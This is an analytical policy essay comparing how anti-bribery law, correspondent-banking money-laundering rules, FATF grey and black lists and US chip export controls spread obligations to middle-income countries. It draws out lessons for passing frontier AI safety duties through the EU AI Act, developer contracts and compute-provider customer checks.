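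The bill existed because of the Convention and passed when it did because of the protests. Brazil's best-known corruption scandal, the Lava Jato investigation into the state oil company Petrobras, began in March 2014, too late to influence the bill's passage, but it gave companies a strong reason to take the new law seriously. American cases against major Brazilian companies also came too late, as the settlements with Braskem and the aircraft maker Embraer date from 2016.

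The influence of multinationals on Brazil's Clean Company Act is clearest in the rules on compliance programmes. The Act reduces penalties for companies that have such programmes, and a 2015 decree lists what a good one includes, such as support from senior management, risk assessment, training, checks on third parties, and checks before mergers. American prosecutors had been asking for the same things in settlements for years, and many foreign subsidiaries in Brazil already had them. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention required Brazil to punish companies but did not specify what a compliance programme should include.

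Russia went further on paper than the FCPA, which does not require companies in general to have an anti-corruption programme. Since 1 January 2013, Article 13.3 of Russia's anti-corruption law has required every organisation to take measures against corruption. The suggested measures include appointing someone responsible, adopting a code of ethics, managing conflicts of interest and preventing false accounts. The article carried no specific penalty for doing nothing, but a company that had taken precautions could cite them in its defence against a bribery charge.

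The timing again suggests the Convention's influence, since it took effect for Russia in April 2012, while the country was seeking OECD membership. But the treaty does not require countries to make compliance programmes compulsory either. The article was part of a package of amendments mostly about officials' spending, introduced at a time when the government wanted to look tough on corruption after large street protests. Multinationals facing FCPA charges had already provided a model by bringing American-style programmes into their Russian operations. Daimler's Russian subsidiary, for example, pleaded guilty to such charges in 2010.

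In both countries, the treaty put corporate liability on the agenda, domestic politics decided when lawmakers acted, and multinationals' practices supplied much of the wording. Two cases cannot prove this, and other explanations also fit the order of events. But neither history supports the idea that multinationals' compliance programmes become national law by themselves.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

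The EU AI Act also reaches companies abroad through the products they sell in Europe. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer outside the EU must generally appoint an EU representative whom the AI Office can contact. An American or Chinese developer that sells in Europe is therefore in much the same position as a German company that lists its shares in New York.

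A New York listing exposes a company to the FCPA for bribes almost anywhere in the world, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models on the EU market. A developer could therefore, in principle, offer a different, less carefully tested model in Brazil.

The "Brussels effect" is the main argument for expecting developers not to do this. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term for the EU's ability to set worldwide standards without negotiating them. Bradford gives five conditions. The EU market must be too large for companies to abandon, the EU must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must also protect people who cannot move elsewhere, such as consumers, and following one standard everywhere must be cheaper than running separate versions. Under these conditions, companies adopt the EU rule worldwide. Once they have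 paid to comply, they may support similar laws in other countries, which would bind their competitors too.

For AI the last condition matters most, and it holds for some duties better than others. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers have a strong reason to sell the same one in many countries. If a developer tests a model and protects its weights from theft to comply with EU law, Brazilian customers benefit even if Brazil passes no law of its own. But the developer sends its incident reports to the EU's AI Office, and the Act doesn't require it to send copies to the Brazilian government.

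Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta did not let EU-based companies use its open-weight models that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Others have launched features later in Europe than elsewhere. Such decisions weaken the Brussels effect, because a model that never enters the EU market does not have to meet the EU's standards. Even so, the frontier developers with the most at stake in Europe are mainly American, and the US state laws already bind many of them.

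### Which AI duties a contract can pass to deployers

Contracts already link developers with deployers around the world. In their usage terms, large developers prohibit uses of their models such as building weapons or attacking computer systems, and reserve the right to suspend customers who violate these terms. Cloud companies pass similar terms to resellers, who pass them to their own customers. On paper, this chain resembles the one between the German manufacturer and its broker.

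The developer has one advantage over Millicom, which could not see what was going on inside a company it mostly owned. When a customer uses a closed model over the internet, every request goes through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can look for signs of misuse and close an account within minutes.

The developer has much less reason to check on its customers, though. The FCPA makes the manufacturer liable for bribes that it knows its broker will pay, so it sends questionnaires and auditors. None of the four AI laws makes a developer similarly liable for a customer's misconduct. Developers police customers to protect their own reputations, avoid lawsuits and prevent serious harm, and these motives may be strong for weapons but weak for ordinary fraud.

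The manufacturer can set conditions because it pays the broker, whereas the deployer pays the AI developer. A ministry or large bank can use procurement clauses to make its supplier promise safety information and prompt warnings, but a small buyer usually has to accept the standard terms. A middle-income country could get better terms by pooling government purchases.

Incident reporting is the easiest of the five kinds of duty in the AI laws to pass on by contract. The EU Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of" serious incidents and report them, and the Code of Practice asks its signatories to make it easy for downstream companies and users to report problems to them. A developer that requires a Nigerian bank to report failures gets information that helps it meet its own legal duty. This is the closest parallel to how the FCPA makes a multinational demand records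 from its agents.

A developer can pass only some of its testing, audit and security duties to deployers. Its contract with a bank can require the bank to test its assistant before launch and protect the credentials that give access to the model, and can let the developer inspect the bank's controls. Duties that concern the model itself, including the entire safety framework, stay with the developer, although a cloud company that stores the weights can take on the duty to protect them.

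The licence of an open-weight model can also forbid misuse, but the developer has no account to close when somebody ignores it.

Some multinationals responded to stricter anti-bribery law by avoiding risky countries, and developers might respond to stricter AI safety obligations in the same way. A developer loses little by refusing to serve a small country, but deployers there might then turn to open-weight models with no supervision.

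The comparison with anti-bribery law therefore holds well for the EU's reach over foreign developers, and for incident reporting and restrictions on use, but poorly for the duties that deal most directly with catastrophic risk. Those duties may still protect people in countries without AI laws, but only because developers sell the same model there. Local deployers would not have learned how to carry them out.

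## Money-laundering rules enforced through correspondent banks

A bank in a middle-income country that wants to pay someone in dollars usually needs an account at a bank in the United States. The American bank is called the correspondent and the account holder the respondent. US law requires the correspondent to guard against money laundering through the account, so it makes demands about how the respondent checks its own customers. Money-laundering rules therefore reach the local bank through a supplier it can hardly do without, whereas anti-bribery rules reach a Vietnamese broker through a client it wants to keep.

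### A dollar payment from Nairobi to Izmir

Suppose a flour miller in Nairobi buys a machine from a factory in Izmir, Turkey, for $200,000, with the contract priced in dollars. The miller's bank takes the equivalent in Kenyan shillings from the miller's account. It then sends a message, normally over the SWIFT network that links banks, telling its correspondent in New York to pay the factory's bank. The New York bank checks the names in the message against US sanctions lists, runs the payment through software that looks for suspicious patterns, and deducts $200,000 plus a fee from the Kenyan bank's account.

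If the Turkish bank also has an account at that New York bank, the New York bank adds $200,000 to it. If the Turkish bank uses a different American correspondent, the New York bank sends the money there through Fedwire or CHIPS, the two main American systems for large payments. The Turkish bank then credits the factory. The dollars have moved only between accounts in the United States, which gives American authorities power over a sale between a Kenyan firm and a Turkish one.

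The New York bank has never met the miller or the factory. It sees names, account numbers, an amount and perhaps an invoice reference, so it depends on the Kenyan bank to know who the miller is and why a miller would need the machine.

### Why the New York bank asks questions

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires American banks to carry out due diligence on every foreign bank for which they hold a correspondent account, and stricter due diligence on banks with offshore licences or from countries with weak controls. They may not serve shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. A foreign bank with a correspondent account must name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and the American authorities can demand its records. If it ignores the demand, they can order the American bank to close the account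 within ten business days.

Between 2006 and 2009, the American arm of the British bank HSBC gave Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican subsidiary. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the bank, which paid about $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle the case. Penalties like this are rare. The US Treasury and banking regulators said in 2016 that banks correct about 95 per cent of the failings examiners find without any enforcement action. But compliance officers still consider the risk of such a penalty when deciding whether to keep a small foreign bank as a customer.

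The Treasury can also cut off a foreign bank directly. The PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) name a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and bar American banks from holding accounts for it. Even proposing a ban can be enough to cut a bank off. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN proposed one on ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors withdrew their money, ABLV could no longer get dollars, and eleven days later the European Central Bank declared that it was failing or likely to fail.

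### How the demand reaches local customers

The Kenyan bank first encounters these rules when it fills out paperwork. Many correspondents use a standard questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. Its more than 100 questions cover who owns the respondent, whether it serves money-transfer firms or other banks, how it screens payments and who audits its controls. The correspondent may visit, and it will also consider whether FATF has publicly listed Kenya.

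The correspondent bank in New York then monitors payments. If the miller sends five payments in a week to a company that sells phones, the correspondent's software may flag them, and the correspondent will ask the Kenyan bank for invoices. FATF's guidance does not require a correspondent to check each of its respondent's customers, but these requests have much the same effect, because the Kenyan bank must be able to answer them about anyone who sends dollars. So it asks the miller for its owners' names and a contract before it sends the money.

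Respondent banks that answer their correspondent's questions badly or slowly may lose the account, and they pass this threat on to their own customers. A local bank that fears losing access to dollars may close the accounts of money changers, charities or remittance firms. These customers have little recourse. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026) point out in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* that suspicion justifies intervention well below the threshold of proof. The ban on tipping off also limits what a bank may tell the person it suspects.

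All this can happen without a new Kenyan law. If a legislature later requires the same checks, it adds little burden for larger banks, which already perform them. They may perform them poorly, though, because a respondent bank can fill in a questionnaire without changing its practices much.

### The retreat of correspondent banks

Correspondents also respond by de-risking, which means ending relations with a whole class of customers or countries because checking them costs more than they bring in. Suppose the yearly checks on one respondent cost $60,000 and each payment earns $20. The correspondent breaks even at 3,000 payments a year, so it loses money on a Pacific island bank that sends 2,000, even if every payment is legitimate. Charging $30 per payment would cover the checks, but no fee a small bank can afford would cover the risk of a penalty in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

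*On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, uses records of SWIFT messages to measure how far banks withdrew from correspondent relationships. Active relationships fell by about 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. Banks retreated furthest from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance. That fits the explanation that compliance drove the withdrawal, but weakly governed countries are often also small, and banks were cutting unprofitable business everywhere after the financial crisis.

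Some countries have lost far more correspondent banking relationships than the worldwide average. The World Bank estimates that the Pacific islands lost about 60 per cent of theirs between 2011 and 2022, roughly twice the global rate. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2016 that only two of nine banks in Belize still had correspondents offering a full service.

The best evidence on trade comes from emerging Europe. Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, followed firms whose banks had lost correspondents. The firms exported less and made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their revenue and employment fell. These firms had not changed their conduct, and most had presumably done nothing to draw a regulator's attention.

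Total remittances, the money migrants send home, show no such damage. The World Bank estimated that low- and middle-income countries received about $656 billion in 2023, far more than a decade earlier, and the average cost of sending $200 fell from about 9 per cent in 2011 to a little over 6 per cent. The harm falls on particular routes. In 2015 a small Californian bank that handled a large share of transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the accounts of the firms that sent them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2018 that firms sending money to fragile countries had lost bank accounts and turned to cash couriers. Couriers leave far fewer records than banks, so in those places the checks made dirty money harder to find.

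### The orders against three Mexican institutions

On 25 June 2025 FinCEN named three Mexican institutions as primary money-laundering concerns in connection with opioid trafficking and forbade American financial institutions to send money to them or receive it from them. FinCEN was using a power from a 2024 law against fentanyl for the first time. The power lets it prohibit payments by order, whereas with ABLV it had to propose a rule and invite comments.

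| Institution | Main allegations | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| CIBanco, a bank with over $7 billion in assets | An employee helped open an account in 2023 to launder $10 million for a member of the Gulf Cartel; the bank processed over $2.1 million in payments to Chinese suppliers of drug ingredients | Sold its trust business to the bank Multiva; lost its licence in October 2025 and went into liquidation |
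| Intercam, a bank with over $4 billion in assets | Executives met suspected members of the Jalisco cartel in 2022 to discuss laundering; the bank processed over $1.5 million in similar payments | Kapital Bank took over its business |
| Vector, a brokerage managing nearly $11 billion | A courier for the Sinaloa Cartel moved $2 million through it between 2013 and 2021; it processed over $1 million in similar payments | Moved its clients to a rival brokerage, Finamex |

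The sums are tiny compared with the institutions' assets, and all three denied wrongdoing. Mexico's finance ministry said the only information it could check concerned transfers to legally registered Chinese companies, and that its own inspections had found administrative faults. President Claudia Sheinbaum asked for proof. None of this slowed events much, because the orders could take effect without a court ruling and the institutions' partners had no reason to wait for one.

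The orders were due to take effect on 21 July, but the Treasury postponed them to 4 September and then to 20 October, citing Mexico's cooperation. Within days of the orders being announced, Mexican regulators had taken over management of all three institutions, and CIBanco said that Visa had disconnected its cards from international payments. By the time the ban came into force, the three had sold or were winding up most of the business it would have cut off.

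In July Mexico amended its main AML law for businesses outside banking. The amendments lowered the ownership stake that makes someone a company's controlling owner from 50 to 25 per cent, brought property developers under the rules, and required risk assessments, automated monitoring and audits. The American orders were probably not the main cause, since the bill was already before Congress in June and Mexico was preparing for its next FATF review, but they probably made the bill harder to oppose. Their clearest effect was on the three firms and on the other Mexican banks that saw how quickly those firms collapsed.

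### Computing power as the AI counterpart

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations own that many, so most rent them from cloud companies, much as a Kenyan bank gets access to the dollar system through a correspondent bank. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to check their customers as banks do. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced chips.

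Under the proposal, a cloud company would identify customers whose total operations exceed a threshold, keep records, watch for fraud and report those matching a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Cloud companies can work out the total from their bills, because they charge by the chip-hour. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, a developer would need about 70 million chip-hours to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. At $2 an hour the bill would be $140 million, so a cloud company could hardly overlook such a customer. The customer could split the work between several companies, as launderers split deposits, so the proposal calls for the companies to work together.

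Egan and Heim argued for renting out computing power rather than selling chips because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. For the same reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which would drive them to Chinese suppliers, where the United States couldn't monitor them. They also mention a bolder proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the United States allow sales of the most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. Access to computing power would then serve as leverage, as access to dollar clearing does in the AML system.

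*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies in this position could protect models from theft, keep records of use, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and refuse service to those who break the rules. From billing and basic hardware data, a company can probably distinguish a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and can measure the run's size. It cannot tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

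The United States took a first step in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The order is no longer in force (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*), so the AI safety version of the idea lapsed before it had spread anywhere.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Customer checks came back into use as a tool against China. Since 2022 American export controls have stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies could still rent the chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

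The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

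According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule still applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips, and linked sites count as one data centre. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s reach it. At the rate assumed above, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. It counts the capacity they can use at one time, whereas Egan and Heim suggested counting the total they consume.

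The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all middle-income countries except Singapore, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which was also responsible for the Mexican orders.

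### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's trade minister said on 18 November, before the rule had taken effect, that the country's data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Six days later, the United States had just blacklisted seven companies linked to suspected chip diversion, including Singapore's Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment agency was to advise every data centre not to host, lease space to or serve any of them. The government of a middle-income country was passing an American list on to its own firms without a treaty or a new Malaysian law.

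Malaysia had a great deal to lose, because data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). A property consultant in Johor, the state with most of the data-centre boom, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. Singapore also treated the matter as one of reputation. Its government said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

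Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that on 13 November, three days before the rule appeared, bankers said about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had already stalled. This looks like de-risking, in which banks avoid a whole category of project because they cannot tell which ones will cause trouble. The evidence is thin, since it consists of executives' impressions from a few nervous weeks, and some of the projects may have been speculative anyway.

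### How far chips resemble dollars

American authorities can control dollar payments because the payments pass through accounts at banks they supervise. Computing power has no similar central point of control. An American company designs most of the leading chips, factories mainly in Taiwan make them, and a Malaysian company may own the building where they run. Once the chips are installed, American authorities cannot switch them off the way a correspondent bank can close an account. They can threaten to block the owner's next order, but this has much less effect on an owner who already has enough chips than on one who wants to expand.

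A cloud company can see about as little of its customers' business as a correspondent bank can. The New York bank can see that $200,000 went to Izmir but not whether the machine it was meant to pay for exists, and the cloud company can see a huge training run but not whether the resulting model could help someone make a pathogen. Banks deal with this by demanding proof of the respondent bank's controls. Cloud companies could likewise demand a customer's safety framework and an auditor's report before renting out enough chips for a frontier model. No law yet requires this, and many of these cloud companies are themselves frontier developers or their close partners.

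Cloud customers who dislike the questions can leave their provider more easily than a Kenyan bank can stop using the dollar. They can turn to Chinese chips or rent computing power in a less strict country, which is why Heim and colleagues think such a scheme needs the support of many governments. Deployers hardly need a cloud provider. The Nigerian bank with an AI assistant uses far too little computing power to cross any threshold, and it can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Ansari points out that checks designed for a few large training customers would have to handle vast numbers of small automated requests at the deployment stage.

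The largest difference is that a correspondent checks whether a bank has adequate controls, while the November rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. A bank from almost any country can pass the correspondent's check. Under the November rule, a careful Chinese developer needs a licence to rent chips that a careless developer from an unlisted country can rent without limit. The rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it contains no safety test that a customer could satisfy. It also formally abolishes an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights. The policy has also been unsteady. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped the presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and allowed case-by-case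 approval.

Safety duties may follow anyway, because a data centre that can trace its customers' owners and measure their use has most of what a safety check would need. FATF's rules expanded in a similar way from drug money to terrorist financing, using the same banks and reports. But governments backed that expansion because they broadly agreed on its purpose. Many countries see chip controls as one side's weapon in a trade conflict, and they may also resent a safety duty imposed through those controls.

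Control over chips, like control over dollars, can already make middle-income countries act quickly. Malaysia responded in days, where a law would have taken years. Control over chips has not yet spread AI safety duties in the same way, but it could. If the United States made a safety framework a condition of renting chips at scale, the requirement would probably spread fast among companies trying to train large models in Malaysia or Brazil. It would barely affect the far larger number of firms there that only use such models.

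## Public lists of deficient countries

The American measures against CIBanco and Megaspeed targeted individual firms. FATF names whole countries, to push their governments to change how they police dirty money. It cannot fine a country or close a bank account, so its lists put pressure on a government only if banks, investors and other governments treat the country worse, or if the government expects them to. There is good evidence that governments expect worse treatment, though the evidence that it happens is much weaker.

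### The blacklist of 2000

FATF had no list of deficient countries for its first ten years. Its founders considered one but rejected it, preferring to persuade one another through peer review. But they once threatened to expel Austria, which gave up a financial secrecy law as a result.

Persuasion worked less well on countries outside FATF. Small states with large financial sectors sold secrecy, so FATF's rules threatened their business. *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (Nershi, 2021) reports that in February 2000 FATF published criteria for naming "non-cooperative countries and territories", along with countermeasures its members could take, from warning their banks to imposing full economic sanctions. FATF reviewed 29 jurisdictions and blacklisted 15 of them that June.

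The four biggest offshore centres on the list (the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama) quickly met every demand. Seven others, including Israel and Russia, made significant concessions, and three more did enough to avoid sanctions. Only Nauru, a tiny Pacific state that had licensed hundreds of shell banks, moved too slowly, and the United States imposed its own financial sanctions on it. Russia went from the blacklist to FATF membership within three years.

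FATF blacklisted more countries in 2001, among them Nigeria and Indonesia, and then stopped adding to the list. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank disliked a process in which a small group of countries judged non-members by rules the non-members had never accepted. The last country left the blacklist in 2006.

### Getting on and off the list

The present system dates from 2010. It also covers FATF's own members, and Turkey and South Africa have both spent time on the grey list. FATF bases its decisions mainly on a country's mutual evaluation, in which foreign experts grade its laws against each of the 40 Recommendations and grade how well its system works in practice on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether prosecutors pursue launderers. The Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025) lists four results, any one of which can lead to listing.

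| What the experts grade | Result that can lead to listing |
|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 15 or more in the bottom two of four grades |
| Six core Recommendations: the crimes of laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer due diligence, record keeping, and suspicious-transaction reports | Three or more in the bottom two grades |
| The 11 outcomes | Nine or more in the bottom two of four grades, at least two of them in the lowest |
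| The 11 outcomes | Six or more in the lowest grade |

A country can have every law FATF asks for and still end up on the list because its police and regulators do little to enforce them.

FATF pursues only some of the countries that fail its evaluations. Its criteria for the current round (FATF 2024) give priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sector exceeds $10 billion, twice the earlier threshold. FATF leaves out countries that the United Nations classes as least developed unless they pose a significant risk. Even then, it may give them two years to improve before listing them. FATF expects the new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. Most sizable middle-income countries can still be listed.

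Other governments typically get a year or more to fix their weaknesses in private. If they fail, FATF asks for a "high-level political commitment" to an action plan with deadlines, and then publishes the country's name. In October 2024, Côte d'Ivoire committed to a plan that included verifying who really owns companies, supervising financial firms according to risk, and investigating more money laundering. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and called for a visit to check that the reforms had begun and would last. The country left the list on 30 October.

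The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which left the list on the same day, took four years, while Iceland and Malta each took about one. Syria and Yemen completed their plans in 2014 but are still on the list because FATF's experts have not been able to visit them safely. Countries can also be listed again after leaving, as Cambodia, Nicaragua, Pakistan and Panama have been.

### The lists after the October 2026 meeting

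FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 entries on 19 June 2026. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries the US Treasury's notice to American banks, lists no additions, so 18 jurisdictions remain. Most are middle-income countries.

| List | Jurisdictions | What FATF asks of other countries |
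|---|---|---|
| Blacklist, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial dealings with them |
| Blacklist, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Check customers and payments there more closely |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands, Yemen | Take FATF's findings into account when assessing risk |

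The grey list carries little legal weight. FATF does not ask for closer checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it says its standards do not envisage de-risking. Some governments went further. British law used to require closer checks on customers from grey-listed as well as blacklisted countries. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), since 30 June 2026 a FATF listing has automatically triggered these checks only for blacklisted countries, although firms must still make them wherever they judge the risk to be high. The EU draws up its own list, as the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains.

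Vietnam has moved much more slowly than Côte d'Ivoire. It made its commitment in June 2023, and its last deadlines expired in May 2025. That October, Deputy Prime Minister Ho Duc Phoc chaired a review meeting where the work was described as a top national priority, according to the Vietnam Banks Association's *Vietnam intensifies anti-money laundering efforts, pushing to exit FATF grey list* (2025). In June 2026 FATF still listed ten areas of unfinished work, from regulating cryptocurrency firms to recording who owns companies. A week later another deputy prime minister signed a new national action plan, as Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d’action contre le blanchiment d’argent* (2026) reports.

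Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, report that FATF warned Vietnam about its slow progress at the October meeting. FATF could move Vietnam to the blacklist, as it did with Myanmar in October 2022 after Myanmar's deadlines had passed.

### The dispute over what a listing costs

In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse published the best-known evidence of harm. Using quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements for 2010 to 2015, she found that cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks in different countries, were about 14 per cent lower when a country was on one of FATF's lists. The median fall during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was 10 per cent.

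A 2024 re-analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* found that this result came from a small part of the data. Morse's calculation controlled for seven economic indicators, such as inflation and government debt, and dropped every country-quarter (one country over three months) missing any of them. This left 656 of 3,288 country-quarters and ten of 47 countries.

Gaps in the data are rarely random, and non-random gaps can distort the result. A country that reports its bank lending every quarter but never publishes an interest-rate figure drops out of the calculation, however it fared on the list. The country-quarters that remained had unusually low bank liabilities. For some countries, every remaining quarter was one spent on the list, so the calculation could not compare their lending before and after listing.

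In the re-analysis, removing the seven indicators but keeping the same 656 country-quarters still gave a fall of about 14 per cent, so the indicators themselves mattered little. Without the indicators, the researchers could use 2,680 country-quarters, from 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed. The fall then shrank to less than 3 per cent, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. When the researchers instead filled in the missing data with estimates, the effect became slightly positive, but also too small to distinguish from chance.

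The other problem is that FATF lists countries at different times, and the usual method compares a newly listed country with all the others, including some that FATF listed earlier. Suppose FATF lists one country in 2011 and another in 2014, and the second country's bank lending falls by 5 per cent in the following year. If the first country is recovering and its lending grows by 6 per cent that year, the method may count the 11-point difference as harm from listing. If the first country's lending is still falling, the method will understate the harm.

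A newer method avoids this by grouping countries by listing date and comparing each group only with countries FATF never listed. Using this method and data up to 2020, the re-analysis found no significant effect of listing on bank liabilities, foreign purchases of shares and bonds, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

Listing may still be harmful. The newer method's estimate for quarterly bank liabilities is very imprecise, ranging from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, and Morse's 14 per cent fall is well inside that range. The simpler calculation, with 2,680 country-quarters, is precise enough to exclude an average fall of 14 per cent, but it uses the flawed comparison. Together, the two results make a large average effect unlikely, but a small one, or serious harm to a few countries, remains possible.

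Two other studies find harm. Nershi compared each country on the 2000 blacklist with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of similar countries chosen to match it before the listing. The gap between them after the listing is the estimated effect. In the decade after listing, income per person fell below the twin's in a third of the countries. Richer countries with large service sectors lost the most, and poorer ones lost almost nothing.

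Some of that loss may have other causes. The OECD published a list of 35 tax havens in the same month as FATF's blacklist, and several countries were on both. Most blacklisted states also complied quickly, so an offshore centre may have lost clients because it abolished the secrecy they were paying for. That loss would come from obeying FATF, and a government would have to weigh it against the cost of staying on the list.

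The other study, a 2021 paper by IMF staff, estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after grey-listing. The effect seems implausibly large, since many developing countries receive less foreign capital than that in an ordinary year. The Basel Institute on Governance, which cites the figure, also gives the counterexample of Croatia, whose credit rating S&P Global raised while the country was on the grey list. But Croatia had just adopted the euro, an advantage most grey-listed countries lack.

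The studies disagree partly because they examine different lists and measure different kinds of money over different periods. The 2000 blacklist came with a threat of sanctions and fell largely on places that depended on offshore banking, whereas today's grey list carries no call for sanctions and mostly names countries with more varied economies. Nauru faced American sanctions as well as a listing. A listing can also harm a country in ways that none of the studies would detect, such as by making its exporters wait longer for payment or its banks spend more on paperwork.

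Investors could also have reacted before the listing, because the evaluation report is usually public a year or more earlier. A bank that has read it learns nothing new from the list. The re-analysis found no significant decline before listing, but that estimate is just as imprecise.

Grey-listing is a weaker threat than most finance ministries assume. It probably does little harm to the average country, though a country that depends on foreign banks, or that the United States is also pursuing, may lose a great deal.

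### Why governments reform anyway

Governments act as if being listed is damaging. Sharman quotes an official who compared the prospect of blacklisting to "a gun to the head". Governments hire consultants to prepare for their evaluations, and industry groups in the Philippines and Thailand have lobbied for reform out of fear of the lists. When Côte d'Ivoire left the grey list, allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) predicted that this could help the country attract foreign finance and investment.

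The 2024 re-analysis calls this a "rational myth", a sociological term for a procedure that organisations adopt because it looks rational and technical, without checking whether it works. FATF has a handbook of nearly 200 pages, trained experts and the support of the world's largest economies, so ministers assume that banks obey its lists. They pass laws to escape the listing, and other ministers take the new laws as proof that being listed hurts.

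The researchers interviewed seven people who had worked on customer checks for governments, banks or the companies that serve them. The interviewees described banks that screen customers against hundreds of lists, many of which conflict. Specialised companies also sell banks detailed profiles of individual customers, which tell a bank more about a Kenyan miller than Kenya's presence on the grey list does. Nine of the 107 questions in the Wolfsberg Group's questionnaire for respondent banks mention FATF, but none is about its lists.

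The seven interviews are a small sample, and the interviewees know large international banks best. A small correspondent bank that doesn't want to study Kenya may well use the grey list as a shortcut. Sharman also describes how private risk ratings spread the pressure indirectly. If a rating company counts a listing against a country, the warning reaches banks that never look at FATF's website. Staff at such companies told the researchers that their formulas include the lists alongside ratings from Transparency International, the World Bank and others, but give the lists no special weight. The Basel Institute leaves the lists out of its own country index because the evaluation reports already cover the same weaknesses. However, it sells subscribers forecasts of which countries FATF will list next, which suggests that some of them think a listing matters.

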